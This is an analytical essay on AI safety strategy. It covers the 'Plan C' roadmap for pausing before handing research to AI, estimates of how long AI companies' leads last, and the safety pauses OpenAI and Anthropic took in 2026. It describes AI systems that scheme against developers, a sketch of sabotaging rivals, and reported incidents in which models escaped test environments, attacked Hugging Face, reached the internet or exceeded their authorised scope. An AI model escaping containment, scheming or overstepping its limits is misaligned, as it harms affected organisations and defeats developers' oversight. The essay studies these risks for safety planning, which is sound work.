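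Both models treat winning as a very large prize. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that the benefits of racing may be overestimated, and that racing makes opponents more likely to race. If coming second is better than developers think, correcting their mistake would be like lowering enmity (e) in the 2013 model, and the same lead would support more safety. The claim about opponents is harder to fit into that model, which takes enmity as given. If a leader made its rivals less hostile by slowing down, which it might, then slowing down would harm the leader less than the model implies.

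### Plan C's four phases

Greenblatt and Larsen's roadmap for Plan C describes how to use the time. It has four phases, divided mostly by how capable the AI systems are.

The preparation phase has already begun and lasts until AI systems roughly triple the labour that goes into AI research, or can do nearly everything that a fairly senior research engineer at an AI company did in early 2025. Until then, the systems are too weak either to pose major existential risks directly or to transform safety research.

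In the mitigation phase, AI systems are strong enough that scheming becomes a serious concern. A scheming system secretly works against its developers while appearing cooperative. The company keeps making its systems more capable, restrains them in case they are scheming, and gets as much safety work out of them as it can.

The pause starts when the systems are capable enough that they could take over AI development and safety research if people could trust them. This threshold depends only on capability, so a badly misaligned system can reach it. Larsen's 80% range for how much such systems would speed up AI research is 5 to 100 times, and he says he is pretty uncertain even about that range. During the pause, the company stops raising general capabilities and works on making the systems trustworthy and on narrow skills they still lack.

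The last phase begins at handoff, when AI systems start to build their successors, deal with outside dangers and make the strategic decisions. They still have to stop someone else from building a misaligned superintelligence, and Greenblatt and Larsen sketch several ways this could go. If the systems find a way to align superintelligence that takes little extra time or resources, the company can give it to rivals, who would probably use it. If the method takes a lot of either, rivals in a hurry won't use it, so the company has to outpace them, get governments to restrict them, or sabotage them. The sketch of sabotage extends to the company taking over the world, so a plan has to do more than avoid AI takeover.

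Greenblatt and Larsen guess that, in practice, companies will raise capabilities too fast and keep people nominally in charge for too long. The handoff to AI systems would then happen without anyone deciding on it, as people became too slow to follow what the systems were doing. Greenblatt and Larsen think a deliberate handoff would be safer.

### Why the pause comes late

A company can use each month of lead only once. If it pauses early, its researchers do most of the safety work themselves. If it waits, AI systems can do much more of that work in the same month, and the researchers can study the systems they will have to trust instead of weaker ones.

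The argument also holds only if the danger before the threshold is fairly small compared with the danger after it, a condition the roadmap doesn't state outright. If it isn't, waiting for better AI help could mean losing control before the pause begins. Greenblatt and Larsen think a company under Plan C should probably accept a higher chance of losing control early on in exchange for more time to prepare for handoff.

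The company shouldn't spend its whole lead on the pause, because its AI systems will need time after handoff to build their successors carefully. If a rival has caught up by then, the systems will be under the same pressure to cut corners that the company was. The race model gives an extreme version of this, since the leader takes no precautions when Δ = 0. How much of the lead to keep depends on what the company learns. Signs of scheming, or slow progress on making the systems trustworthy, are reasons to pause for longer, while a rival being closer than expected is a reason to pause for less time.

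There are cases where Greenblatt and Larsen would slow down earlier:

- The company has a large lead, so it can afford one pause before the threshold and another at it. They consider this pretty unlikely under Plan C.
- American companies coordinate well but have poor security, and Chinese developers advance mainly by stealing their models and methods. Slowing down then costs almost nothing, because it slows the thieves as well. The American companies could go at whatever pace China would manage by default.

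Greenblatt and Larsen would also go past the threshold without handing off in some cases. More capable systems might do safety research faster, although the two expect human understanding to be the bottleneck, because the systems would have to wait while people checked their work. Continuing past the threshold could also make sense if the company had a method that reliably prevented scheming at higher capabilities but hadn't finished its other preparations. Under Plan D, the safety team might have no choice, because the company would keep training stronger systems whatever the team advised.

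The company can also use AI labour to extend its lead, for example by improving the technology for checking international agreements or by demonstrating dangers to officials. But AI systems may not become useful for much of this until well after the mitigation phase begins, and labour used for it isn't available for alignment.

The roadmap also includes an option called self-immolation. The company stops raising capabilities, lets its rivals overtake it, and puts everything into safety research that it can export to whoever ends up doing the handoff. Giving up its lead is a credible signal to governments and competitors that the company is worried. Rivals might fail to apply the research properly, but Greenblatt and Larsen point out that this is a convenient thing for a company to believe. They think chief executives are quite unlikely to agree to the plan.

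### Magma and the Checklist

Josh Clymer's *Planning for Extreme AI Risks* (2025) asks what "Magma", an imagined responsible developer, should do. Its timing is similar to Plan C's. Magma scales up its AI aggressively until AI meaningfully speeds up AI research, and before then it spends most of its safety resources on preparation. The plans differ more in how they might end. Magma could work towards handing safety research over to AI, securing a long coordinated pause, or giving up its own place at the frontier. Plan C has versions of all three, but handoff is the default.

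Both plans require the careful company to race first and slow down later. If *Against racing to AGI* is right that racing makes rivals race too, the company will lose some of the lead it gains by racing before it can use that lead for safety work.

Sam Bowman, who leads a safety research group at Anthropic, wrote *The Checklist* (2024) about what a developer like Anthropic would need to accomplish. He says staying close to the frontier is perhaps the top priority in the early period, subject to safety constraints that could be very demanding. AI systems then help with the research, and the developer must solve the core problems of alignment, or something almost as difficult, before broadly superhuman models arrive. By that stage, Bowman expects governments and other institutions to be making many of the biggest decisions. In *What's the short timeline plan?*, Hobbhahn called the list insufficient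 given the stakes, though he didn't think Bowman had intended it as an extensive plan.

One of Greenblatt's two main objections to the Checklist was that it had no clear exit plan. He wanted developers to aim for AI systems that could replace human researchers and that people could trust even on questions where they couldn't check the answers. Ideally, these systems would be no smarter than top human experts. Once they existed, he wanted more than three years before anyone needed to build substantially superhuman AI to stay competitive. When a commenter asked what that time was for, Greenblatt replied that people should ask the trusted systems what to do next, and that the systems might well decide to stall for more time.

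Plan C can provide far less than three years. Its lead is at most 12 months, and the pause takes up most of that, so the systems might have a month or two after handoff. Greenblatt effectively co-wrote both proposals, and the difference between them is a good indication of how much of a compromise Plan C is. Governments would have to provide the extra years. Greenblatt proposed that the US and its allies prevent anyone from building AI that is qualitatively smarter than people. A sceptical commenter didn't think the US government would be able and willing to enforce that worldwide, or would become so within five years.

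He also admitted he had no amazing proposals for making the first trusted systems trustworthy. The main idea was to have AI do huge amounts of research under restrictions. A three-year reserve after handoff doesn't help if that research fails, so a company still has to work out how much it can do before handoff.

### From months of lead to months of work

Here is a simple calculation with invented numbers. A company has a 4-month lead and keeps 1 month for after handoff, so it can pause for 3 months. During the pause, AI makes 60% of the safety work five times as fast and doesn't help with the rest. Work that used to take one month now takes

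0.4 + 0.6/5 = 0.52 months,

which is a speed-up of about 1.9. The 3-month pause therefore yields about 5.8 months of work at the old pace.

The case for pausing late is that the same lead yields more work when AI speeds up more of it. If the company had paused early, when AI doubled the speed of only 30% of the work, the work would have gone about 1.2 times as fast overall, and the same 3 months would have yielded 3.5 months of work.

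If the lead is 7 weeks and the company still holds a month in reserve, it can pause for only about two and a half weeks, which yields about 1.2 months of work. The lead is 60% shorter, but the amount of work falls by 80% because the reserve stays the same size.

The table repeats the example for other leads, each with one month held in reserve. The threefold column uses Greenblatt's estimate for part of the mitigation phase.

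| Lead | No help from AI | 60% of the work five times as fast | All work three times as fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 11 months of work | 21 | 33 |
| 4 months | 3 | 5.8 | 9 |
| 7 weeks | 0.6 | 1.2 | 1.8 |
| 1 month | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A one-month lead is within the range that Plan C assumes, but here it leaves no time for the pause. To pause at all, the company would have to shrink its reserve, which would leave its AI systems with less time.

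The part of the work that AI can't speed up soon becomes the limit. Even if AI made the other 60% instant, the overall speed-up would be 2.5 and the 4-month lead would yield 7.5 months of work. Raising the share AI helps with from 60% to 80%, still at five times the speed, would do more, yielding 8.3 months. That improvement adds 2.6 months of work, while another month of lead would add 1.9. With a 7-week lead, the same improvement adds only about two weeks of work, much less than another month of lead would. Research on getting useful safety work out of AI therefore helps most when the lead is fairly long.

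All of this assumes that a month of work is equally useful whenever it happens and that the company knows how long its lead is, which it probably won't. A company that believes it has a 4-month lead but actually has 7 weeks will be overtaken about halfway through its planned pause.

### Which research fits in the time

Some safety research involves many rounds of trial and error. Anthropic has described one such process, in which developers audit a model for signs of misalignment at several points in training. If they find any, they quickly look for the approximate cause, go back to an earlier stage of fine-tuning (training that shapes a model's behaviour after its initial training) and try again. If they keep failing in the same way, they change plans and try to explain why alignment looks intractable.

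Suppose that each round takes two weeks of work, which is also an invented number. The company with a 4-month lead has time for 12 rounds and the company with a 7-week lead has time for 2. Twelve rounds might be enough to fix several problems, or to learn that the approach doesn't work. After two failed rounds, the developers couldn't tell whether they had been unlucky or their approach would never solve the problem. Both round counts are optimistic estimates, because training runs take computing time and extra AI labour may not shorten them much.

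The 4-month lead suits the roadmap's central research. Researchers deliberately create models that are misaligned in ways that resemble scheming, try fixes on them, and look for reasons to think the fixes would work on a real schemer. They also build tests of how well the AI systems would handle their tasks after handoff, train the systems on some of the tests, and hold others back to see whether the improvement carries over. Building good tests may be most of the difficulty, so starting on them before the pause would free up much of those 5.8 months.

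A company that can do 1.2 months of safety work should mostly run existing tests and apply fixes it has already tried on weaker models. It could correct one or two clear faults. If the usual cycle of testing and fixing is too slow, Greenblatt and Larsen would turn to methods that people have strong reason to trust without testing them in the exact situation. Their most promising example is keeping a system's reasoning readable, so that it can't scheme without people noticing. But this depends on how the company designs and trains its models, and it would be hard to add in the last few weeks.

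### How much AI speeds up safety research

The speed-up is at least as uncertain as the lead. Greenblatt estimates that safety research will go about three times as fast, on average, while AI's boost to AI research labour grows from 3 times to 15 times. In one version of the estimate, he raises that boost to the power of 0.6 to get the boost to safety research, which gives 1.9 times at the start of the period and 5.1 times at the end.

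Applying the same rule to Larsen's range of 5 to 100 times for the start of the pause gives a speed-up for safety research of between 2.6 and 16 times. A 3-month pause would then yield between 8 months and 4 years of work. The top of that range is probably too high, since Greenblatt expects safety research to lag further behind as AI gets stronger. Even so, a company could know its exact lead and still have little idea how much safety work it could do in that time. These figures are forecasts by people who helped write the plan, and the exponent of 0.6 is an assumption.

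AI systems could speed up safety research more than other AI research, because safety research probably depends more on labour, which AI systems supply, and less on computing power. But they could also speed it up less, because more of it consists of conceptual arguments that are hard to check. Greenblatt and Larsen think that current systems are better at coding and general AI research than at safety research, and that they are quite good at producing philosophy that sounds valid but isn't. A system might also do poor work because it is optimising for its graders' approval, or because it is scheming to make the research fail.

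Checking the AI's work takes time. In the 4-month example, suppose people need an extra 0.2 months to check the AI's share of each month's worth of work. Each month's worth then takes 0.72 months instead of 0.52, the speed-up falls from 1.9 to 1.4, and the pause yields 4.2 months of work instead of 5.8. If checking takes 0.48 months, AI saves no time. When people can barely check a piece of research, they could quite possibly do it faster themselves.

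Developers could test how good an AI system is at hard-to-check work by giving it problems where people already know the answer or can get it later. Greenblatt and Larsen suggest seeing whether a system can rediscover unpublished safety research, or tell normal models from ones that researchers have trained to scheme. A system that knew only what people knew in 2005 could propose strategies for AI, and people could judge them with hindsight. A system could also design a rocket without any testing, and engineers could then build it and see if it flies. The hope is that skill at these problems carries over to safety research. However, training on them would also make the systems better researchers in general, which could speed up AI progress before the company was ready to pause.

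## How long leads last

Plans B and C both require a lead that can be used up: at least a year over China for Plan B, and 1 to 12 months over the nearest rival for Plan C. Several organisations publish figures relevant to these assumptions, but none measures lead time directly.

### Seven weeks at the top

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, combines results from many benchmarks into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. According to The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year*, OpenAI's GPT-4 topped this index for about a year, until Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus overtook it in February 2024. The lead then changed hands 17 times by June 2026, and the median model stayed on top for about seven weeks. OpenAI's o1 had the second-longest lead, at just over three months.

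A model's time in first place can be longer or shorter than its company's lead over rivals, so the seven-week figure doesn't show that leads are too short for Plan C. A company could hold first place for years while never being more than two weeks ahead. The figure can also make leads look too short, because it treats each model separately and a company's new model can displace its old one. GPT-5.5 Pro, for example, outscored GPT-5.4 Pro, which OpenAI had released seven weeks earlier. In such cases, rivals take longer to catch up than the old model's time in first place. The index also uses release dates, so a company can lose first place to a model that a rival finished months earlier.

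### Three gaps

Individual scores in Epoch AI's May 2026 table give a rough idea of the gap between the top US companies. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro scored 159.4, Google DeepMind's Gemini 3.1 Pro 156.6, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 156.2 and Meta's Muse Spark 155.1. Opus 4.7 roughly equalled GPT-5.4, which had come out six weeks earlier. Muse Spark was about level with models that OpenAI and Anthropic had released two months earlier. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored higher than GPT-5.3 Codex, which OpenAI had released two weeks earlier, but lower than GPT-5.4 Pro, which followed two weeks later. So at release, each of these three models was at most about two months behind the best model from the other companies.

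Even the order is doubtful, because Epoch AI's uncertainty ranges for the four scores overlap heavily and Anthropic had another model, Mythos Preview. That model beat GPT-5.5 on five of the nine capability benchmarks in *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) by the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests AI models for the US government. In November, Anthropic's Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra were the top two models on the index, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*.

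The gap between the US and China is wider. Every model at the frontier of the index since 2023 has come from the US, and Epoch AI finds that Chinese models trailed by an average of seven months, with a range of four to 14. CAISI compares publicly released models using its own tests. In April 2026, it put DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind the frontier. It found that GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June, was about as capable overall as OpenAI's GPT-5.2 from the previous December, a gap of six months.

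Some benchmarks understate this gap. On CAISI's three mathematics benchmarks, GLM-5.2 came within three points of the best US model, but every model CAISI tested scored close to full marks. On PortBench, an unpublished test of rewriting programs in another programming language, GLM-5.2 scored 42%, GPT-5.5 78% and Mythos Preview 80%. Z.ai had ranked GLM-5.2 between Claude Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 on standard coding benchmarks, but CAISI found it significantly weaker than the older Opus 4.6 on a software test CAISI wrote.

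Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) gives the opposite reading. Its evidence is Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot released in July. In tests by the AI evaluator Arena, Kimi K3 beat Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol at front-end coding (building the part of a website or program that users see). It also ranked above Claude Opus 4.8 in Arena's broader text ranking while costing 40% less. But *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found Kimi K3 significantly below the newest frontier models at tasks such as developing exploits (programs that take advantage of a security flaw).

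Both results can be true, since a lead can disappear in one skill and persist in another. For a plan to prevent AI takeover, the most relevant skill may be AI research, and is probably not front-end coding. None of these comparisons directly measures skill at AI research.

The third gap is between closed models, which people can use only through the developer, and open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download and run. Open-weight models have trailed closed ones by an average of four months since January 2026, according to Epoch AI. Its October 2025 estimate was about three months.

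*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) in July 2026, covers only cyber skills. It estimates that leading open-weight models trail the frontier by 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 months for most of 2025. The lower figure comes from 70 short tasks, on which GLM-5.2 did about as well as the best models from four months earlier. The higher figure comes from simulated attacks on whole networks. In one, a 32-step attack that would take a human expert about 20 hours, GLM-5.2 got as far as a model released nearly seven months before it. AISI treats the network results as weaker evidence because it has fewer of those tests.

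Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* includes a newer cyber estimate, from October 2026, that puts Z.ai's GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind. The two organisations use different tests, so this doesn't show that the gap grew again after July.

The open-weight gap and the Chinese gap are largely measured on the same models, because the leading open-weight models in these comparisons are Chinese. Treating the two gaps as separate evidence for a lead of several months counts some of the evidence twice.

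### Looking back and looking forward

For most of these gaps, the researchers take a rival's newest model and measure how much earlier the leader had one as good. Lead time is how long the rival will take to match the leader's current model. The two are equal only if the rival takes as long as the leader did to advance from the first level to the second.

yaroslavvb (2026), in *How far behind is open-source AI?*, explains the difference using another composite index. In June 2026, GLM-5.2 scored 51 on it, matching a GPT-5.4 model from 3.4 months earlier. By then, Claude Fable 5 was already at 60. The 3.4 months tell us nothing about how long Z.ai would need to gain the other nine points.

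Epoch AI reports that open-weight models trail the frontier by an average of four months and 8 points. It compares the 8 points to the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released eight and a half months apart. If open-weight developers improved at OpenAI's pace, they would need about eight months to reach the current frontier, twice the published gap.

AISI warns about the same problem. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, both from April 2026, were among the largest jumps in cyber capability AISI has seen since it began testing. GLM-5.2 caught up with models from before those jumps, and AISI says this doesn't predict whether open-weight models will repeat them. The published gaps could therefore understate the leader's real lead, or overstate it if rivals have found faster ways to catch up.

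### What a month of lead contains

One common measure of AI capability is the length of the tasks an AI can complete, measured by how long they would take a human expert. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* found that this length was doubling roughly every eight months for cyber tasks. If progress has since sped up to a doubling every four months, a four-month lead is one doubling, so when the leader's AI can complete 16-hour tasks, its rival's can complete 8-hour tasks.

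In general, if the lead is L months and the doubling time is D months, the leader's AI can complete tasks 2^(L/D) times as long as its rival's:

| Lead | Doubling every 8 months | Every 4 months | Every 2 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 weeks | 1.15 times as long | 1.3 | 1.7 |
| 4 months | 1.4 | 2 | 4 |
| 12 months | 2.8 | 8 | 64 |

As AI progress speeds up, a lead of the same length becomes a larger gap in capability. By the time Plan C's company pauses, AI will be doing much of the research, and systems built even seven weeks apart might be quite different. The company's managers would then find it harder to agree to the pause, because they would be giving up a larger advantage for the same amount of safety work.

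A fixed lead in capability lasts less time as rivals speed up. A company that is one doubling ahead has a four-month lead if its rivals' AI capability doubles every four months, and a two-month lead if it doubles every two. So a lead measured in 2026 may have changed by the time the company wants to pause.

### Theft, leaks and copying

A rival can also catch up without repeating the leader's work. The fastest way is to steal the weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. The thief can then use the leader's model as soon as it has enough chips to run it. If the leader keeps improving its models and the thief can't, the thief falls behind again. But if the theft happens during Plan C's pause, the thief starts level with the leader and can continue development while the leader waits.

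Leaked methods shorten a lead more slowly than leaked weights, because a rival that learns how the leader trains its models still needs time and chips to do the training. But methods leak more easily than weights. An employee who changes jobs brings years of knowledge, and the new employer can use it for every later model.

The third way is distillation, in which a developer trains its model on the answers of a stronger one. The developer can get these answers as a customer, without breaking into anything. The Decoder reports that the US government's science adviser accused Moonshot of distilling from Anthropic's models. Good benchmark results can't settle this allegation, because a company could get them by distillation or by doing good research.

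The Decoder suggests that distillation may explain why Kimi K3 is so much weaker on cyber exploits than the leading US models. That would make sense if the US models' safeguards blocked most cyber requests from ordinary customers, since a developer copying them would then have few answers to learn from. Competitors also can't distill a model that the leader hasn't released, so a company could partly protect its lead by withholding its best model.

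Anthropic wants the US government to stop distillation and tighten limits on the advanced chips that Chinese developers can get. It argues that democracies could have a commanding lead by 2028 with these policies, and that China would be competitive near the frontier without them. Anthropic has a commercial interest in this, since it competes with the companies the policies would restrict. Its argument implies that the present lead is not secure, as the measured gaps also suggest.

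Public cases are a poor guide to how often companies lose their weights or methods, because a company may not notice the loss and has reasons to keep quiet if it does. The company in Plan C should probably assume that its lead is somewhat shorter than the public figures imply, unless its security is very good.

### Leads that nobody can see

The public figures also miss models that developers use internally. Epoch AI's table lists one such system, Google DeepMind's AI co-mathematician, as unreleased and gives no score for it. Outsiders can't tell whether a system like that puts its developer further ahead.

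The leader has a similar problem, because it knows its own unreleased models but not its rivals'. If it compares its internal model with their public ones, it will tend to overestimate its lead. Say a company has just finished a model, and its rivals' best public model matches what the company had four months ago. The company might conclude that it has a four-month lead. But if the rivals usually wait two months before releasing a model, they may already have something better, and the real lead may be closer to two months.

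Measurement error adds to the uncertainty. In May 2026, Epoch AI's range for GPT-5.5 Pro was 155.8 to 167.5, a spread of about 12 points, which is about a year of progress at the pace between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Comparisons between two models may be less uncertain, since some errors affect both in the same way. In November, Epoch AI switched to a method that gives better-justified ranges and lets it compare models directly. Even with perfect scores for every released model, a company deciding whether to pause for six weeks or three months would still be guessing about the unreleased ones.

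### Whether automated research would widen a small lead

The case for expecting longer leads is that the first company to automate AI research would pull away from the rest. Its AI systems could turn a lead of even a few weeks into a much bigger one.

An example with invented numbers shows what this requires. A leader is two months ahead when its AI becomes good enough to triple the pace of its research. Over the next two months, while its rival works towards the same point, the leader makes six months of progress at the old pace. What happens to the lead then depends on the rival:

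- If the rival's research also triples in pace when it gets there, it covers those six months of progress in two. The difference in capability has tripled, but the lead time is still two months.
- If the rival has fewer chips and its pace only doubles, it needs three months to cover the same distance. Four months later, the lead has grown to five months.
- If the rival gets the leader's AI at the start, by theft or because the leader sells access to it, both speed up together. The rival then reaches the leader's starting point in about three weeks instead of two months.

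Automating research lengthens the lead, measured in months, only if the rival can't repeat the leader's work at the same speed. The most obvious reason it might not be able to is that it has less computing power. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei's AI data centre in Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, has 7% of the computing capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. Comparing two sites doesn't give the ratio between the two countries, but it suggests that an American company might get more out of automated research than a Chinese one. If so, the lead that Plan B depends on could grow without sabotage.

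The case is weaker between American companies. Epoch AI finds that Anthropic's spending on computing power is growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold. If that continued, Anthropic's spending would grow by a third relative to OpenAI's over a year, which is slow compared with leads of a few weeks. AISI also saw large jumps in cyber capability from both companies in April 2026, so neither moved further ahead of the other.

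None of this evidence comes from a company that has fully automated its research. In November 2026, Epoch AI tried six models, including the top two on its index, on real tasks from its own work, and none met the standard it expects of an employee. The short leads since 2024 therefore don't rule out a much longer one later. But Plan C's company can't count on a longer lead, and it would learn whether it had one only after racing to the point where automation begins.

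### Assumed and measured leads

Plan C needs a lead over the nearest rival that won't slow down, which at present is probably another American company. Its leading company would therefore have a lead near the bottom of the range the plan assumes. If domestic regulation held every American developer to the same pace, the relevant rival would be Chinese, and the lead would grow from about two months or less to perhaps four to eight months. This fits fairly well with Lifland's estimate that such regulation adds nearly five months. Plan B starts with roughly half the lead it needs, and the rest would have to come from sabotage or a growing advantage in chips.

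| Plan | Assumed lead | Closest measured gap | What the measure compares |
|---|---|---|---|
| B | At least a year over China; 1 to 3 years in Greenblatt's version | 7 months on average since 2023, ranging from 4 to 14 (Epoch AI); 8 and 6 months for two models from 2026 (CAISI, CAISI) | Chinese models with earlier US models of similar capability |
| C, against US rivals | 1 to 12 months; 2 to 9 in Greenblatt's version | About 2 months or less in spring 2026, judging by scores from Epoch AI | Released models from four US companies |
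| C with domestic regulation, against foreign and open-weight rivals | 1 to 12 months | 4 months overall (Epoch AI); on cyber tasks, 4 to 7 months (AISI) or 6 to 7 (Epoch AI) | Open-weight models with earlier closed ones |
| D | None that the company will spend | The same as for C | The same as for C |
| A and S | None | Not needed | – |

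## Whether developers slow down when the plan needs them to

Plan C needs a leading company that will stop making its AI more capable for weeks or months while rivals carry on. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have all published safety policies that bear on when they would do this, and in 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic each stopped some of their work.

### What the companies have promised

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) publicly committed the company not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without safeguards that keep the risk acceptable, whatever other developers did. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) dropped that pledge. The July revision, *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), requires Anthropic to delay in only two cases, both involving "highly capable" models. These are models that could replace all of Anthropic's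 researchers and engineers at a competitive cost, or that have plausibly doubled the pace of AI progress.

- **Anthropic is in the lead.** It has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. It will delay until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead.
- **Competitors are careful.** Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, can make strong arguments of this kind. It will delay until its own precautions are at least as good as theirs.

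In other cases, Anthropic says only that it "would strongly consider pausing".

The first case is close to Plan C. The trigger is AI that can do the company's research, and Anthropic would respond by delaying and using up its lead. But the policy doesn't define "soon" or "significant". Suppose Anthropic is four months ahead and has no good safety argument. It has promised a three-month delay if any lead above one month is significant, but only a one-month delay if the threshold is three months.

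With a lead of seven weeks, Anthropic could hardly have clear evidence that nobody would soon catch up, so the first commitment probably wouldn't apply. The second doesn't apply if even one close competitor is careless. A company with a short lead over a careless rival therefore has no binding commitment to delay, and Plan C's company is likely to be in roughly that position.

Anthropic's reason for the change is a collective action problem. If one developer pauses while others go ahead with weak safeguards, the least careful developers set the pace and the careful one loses its ability to do safety research. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* describes a second argument, that under the old policy, declaring that a model had crossed a threshold could trigger very burdensome safeguards or even a pause, so Anthropic had a reason not to notice or declare the danger. This argument seems right, but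 it also applies to the new policy. A company that must delay when it has a highly capable model and a clear lead has a reason to doubt that it has either.

Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, defended it in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. He pointed out that Anthropic could always revise the policy and had said it might drop key commitments if other developers weren't making similar ones. A commenter under the LessWrong copy replied that the old text clearly read as unconditional, so the change was massive. Both points seem fair. Anthropic also wrote that the situation it feared, in which it paused and careless rivals didn't, had not yet arisen. It therefore withdrew the pledge before the pledge had put it in that situation, which is a reason to discount similar pledges from any company.

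OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* sets thresholds for dangerous capabilities, the highest of which is "Critical". Forlini's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that the framework committed OpenAI to pausing development of a model that reached this level while it worked out further safeguards. That trigger doesn't depend on rivals, but OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* says the company may adjust its safeguard requirements if another frontier developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first have to confirm that the risks had really changed, publicly admit the adjustment, and judge that it didn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It would also keep its safeguards at a more protective level. In August, Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that OpenAI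 was rewriting the framework.

Google DeepMind included a broader condition in the February 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework, writing that its adoption of the framework's protocols might depend on whether other organisations adopted similar ones.

All three companies allow themselves to do less if a rival is careless. OpenAI's version is the easiest for outsiders to check because the company has to announce that it is using the exception.

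### What they did in 2026

In July, OpenAI's models got out of their isolated environment during cybersecurity tests and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) says the company discovered on 20 July that its own models were responsible. On 7 August, OpenAI said in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra, an unreleased model, had reached the Critical level in cybersecurity. It described the resulting pauses in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) and their partial end in *Path to Astra* (2026). Forlini reports that this was the first time OpenAI had paused any AI development over safety concerns.

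More pauses followed. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* covers OpenAI's pause in September. The Wall Street Journal reported on 28 September that OpenAI had shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra. Anthropic described its own summer pauses in a post on 31 August. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026) describes the longest delay, which was Anthropic's.

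| Dates in 2026 | Trigger | What stopped | Length | What happened next |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July to August | The Hugging Face attack, then the warning about Astra | OpenAI's reinforcement learning (training by reward) on its latest models meant for release | Two weeks | Smaller-scale work continued under stricter controls |
| Until 28 August | The same | OpenAI's largest planned reinforcement learning run | Up to about five and a half weeks, if it began on 20 July | The run restarted; some small experimental runs were still on hold on 1 September |
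| From 7 August | Astra's possible Critical rating | Astra work that did not meet new security rules | Varied | On 1 September, OpenAI confirmed the rating and judged the safeguards good enough for release |
| Summer | Probably three break-ins by Anthropic's models during tests, disclosed in July | Anthropic's external cyber evaluations and its higher-risk training environments | Several weeks for the training environments | – |
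| 20 September to 1 October | An OpenAI research model used a configuration error to reach the internet | Reinforcement learning and internal use of OpenAI's frontier models | 11 days | Both resumed |
| 28 September (reported) | In internal tests, GPT-6.1 Astra did not reliably stay within its authorised scope | The public release planned for October | Shelved | A later version, GPT-6.2 Astra, was near the top of Epoch AI's index in November |
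| November to January | No incident | Pretraining of Anthropic's next flagship model | At least six weeks | Anthropic will extend the delay if safety progress falls short |

### How these pauses compare with Plan C's

In Plan C, the company pauses because its AI systems can take over research, ideally before anything has gone wrong. OpenAI's July and September pauses came after its models had escaped. OpenAI was also slow to recognise the first escape. In late May, an internal team saw agents using an improvised message board and reaching the internet, but the leaders who handled a related security incident in early July didn't know about the board or grasp its significance. OpenAI connected its models to the attack about seven weeks after the team first saw this activity, which is longer than any of its pauses lasted. A company that waits for an incident before pausing has to notice the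 incident, and a scheming AI system would try to hide it.

The restrictions on Astra are a better precedent because OpenAI had written down the threshold in advance and acted when it could not rule out that Astra had reached it. But OpenAI stopped only some of the work, and 25 days later it decided that its safeguards were sufficient. It was judging the safety of a model that it wanted to release. The threshold also concerned hacking, whereas Plan C needs a pause when AI becomes good enough to run AI research, which is when a company would have the most to gain by continuing.

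Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, explained the company's November delay by saying it wanted a higher standard of alignment and safety for its next generation of models than it had at the time. No incident or threshold triggered the delay. Of the motives in these cases, this is the closest to the one Plan C assumes.

All of these pauses are short compared with the three months that a company with a four-month lead could take in the earlier example. They look more adequate if the lead is seven weeks, which allows a pause of two and a half weeks, because OpenAI and Anthropic have both stopped some work for longer than that.

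The scope of these slowdowns is a bigger problem than their length, because under Plan C the company stops raising general capabilities altogether. In August, OpenAI continued smaller training runs, other research and customer products. Anthropic has delayed pretraining, the first and most expensive stage of building a model, but continues smaller-scale research. Amodei acknowledges that this research will make up some, but far from all, of the lost time.

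#### Whether rivals gained

It is too early to say how much the summer pauses set either company back. The pauses roughly coincided, so neither company had much time to advance while the other was paused, and in November they still had the top two models on Epoch AI's index. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Slams the Brakes as Meta Floors the Gas* contrasted OpenAI's August announcement with Meta, which was speeding up, but Meta had started from behind.

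Any loss may also take a long time to show. *“急踩刹车”，OpenAI暂缓前沿模型训练两周* (Liu, 2026) reports that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, still expected to launch a new model soon after the August pause and said the delay would affect later releases. An Anthropic model that starts pretraining in January instead of November will presumably come out later in 2027 than it otherwise would have. If rivals gain from these delays, they may gain most in models that have not been released yet.

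#### What the companies did with the time

OpenAI moved staff to security, safety and alignment. Much of the work it describes was on security and monitoring. Its engineers isolated risky training and testing from the internet and extended automated monitoring to all reinforcement learning and evaluations in which its strongest models use tools. The company also did alignment work, such as training models to stop when a task is impossible. Its largest run was delayed, and it used that time to look for evidence of alignment in smaller runs.

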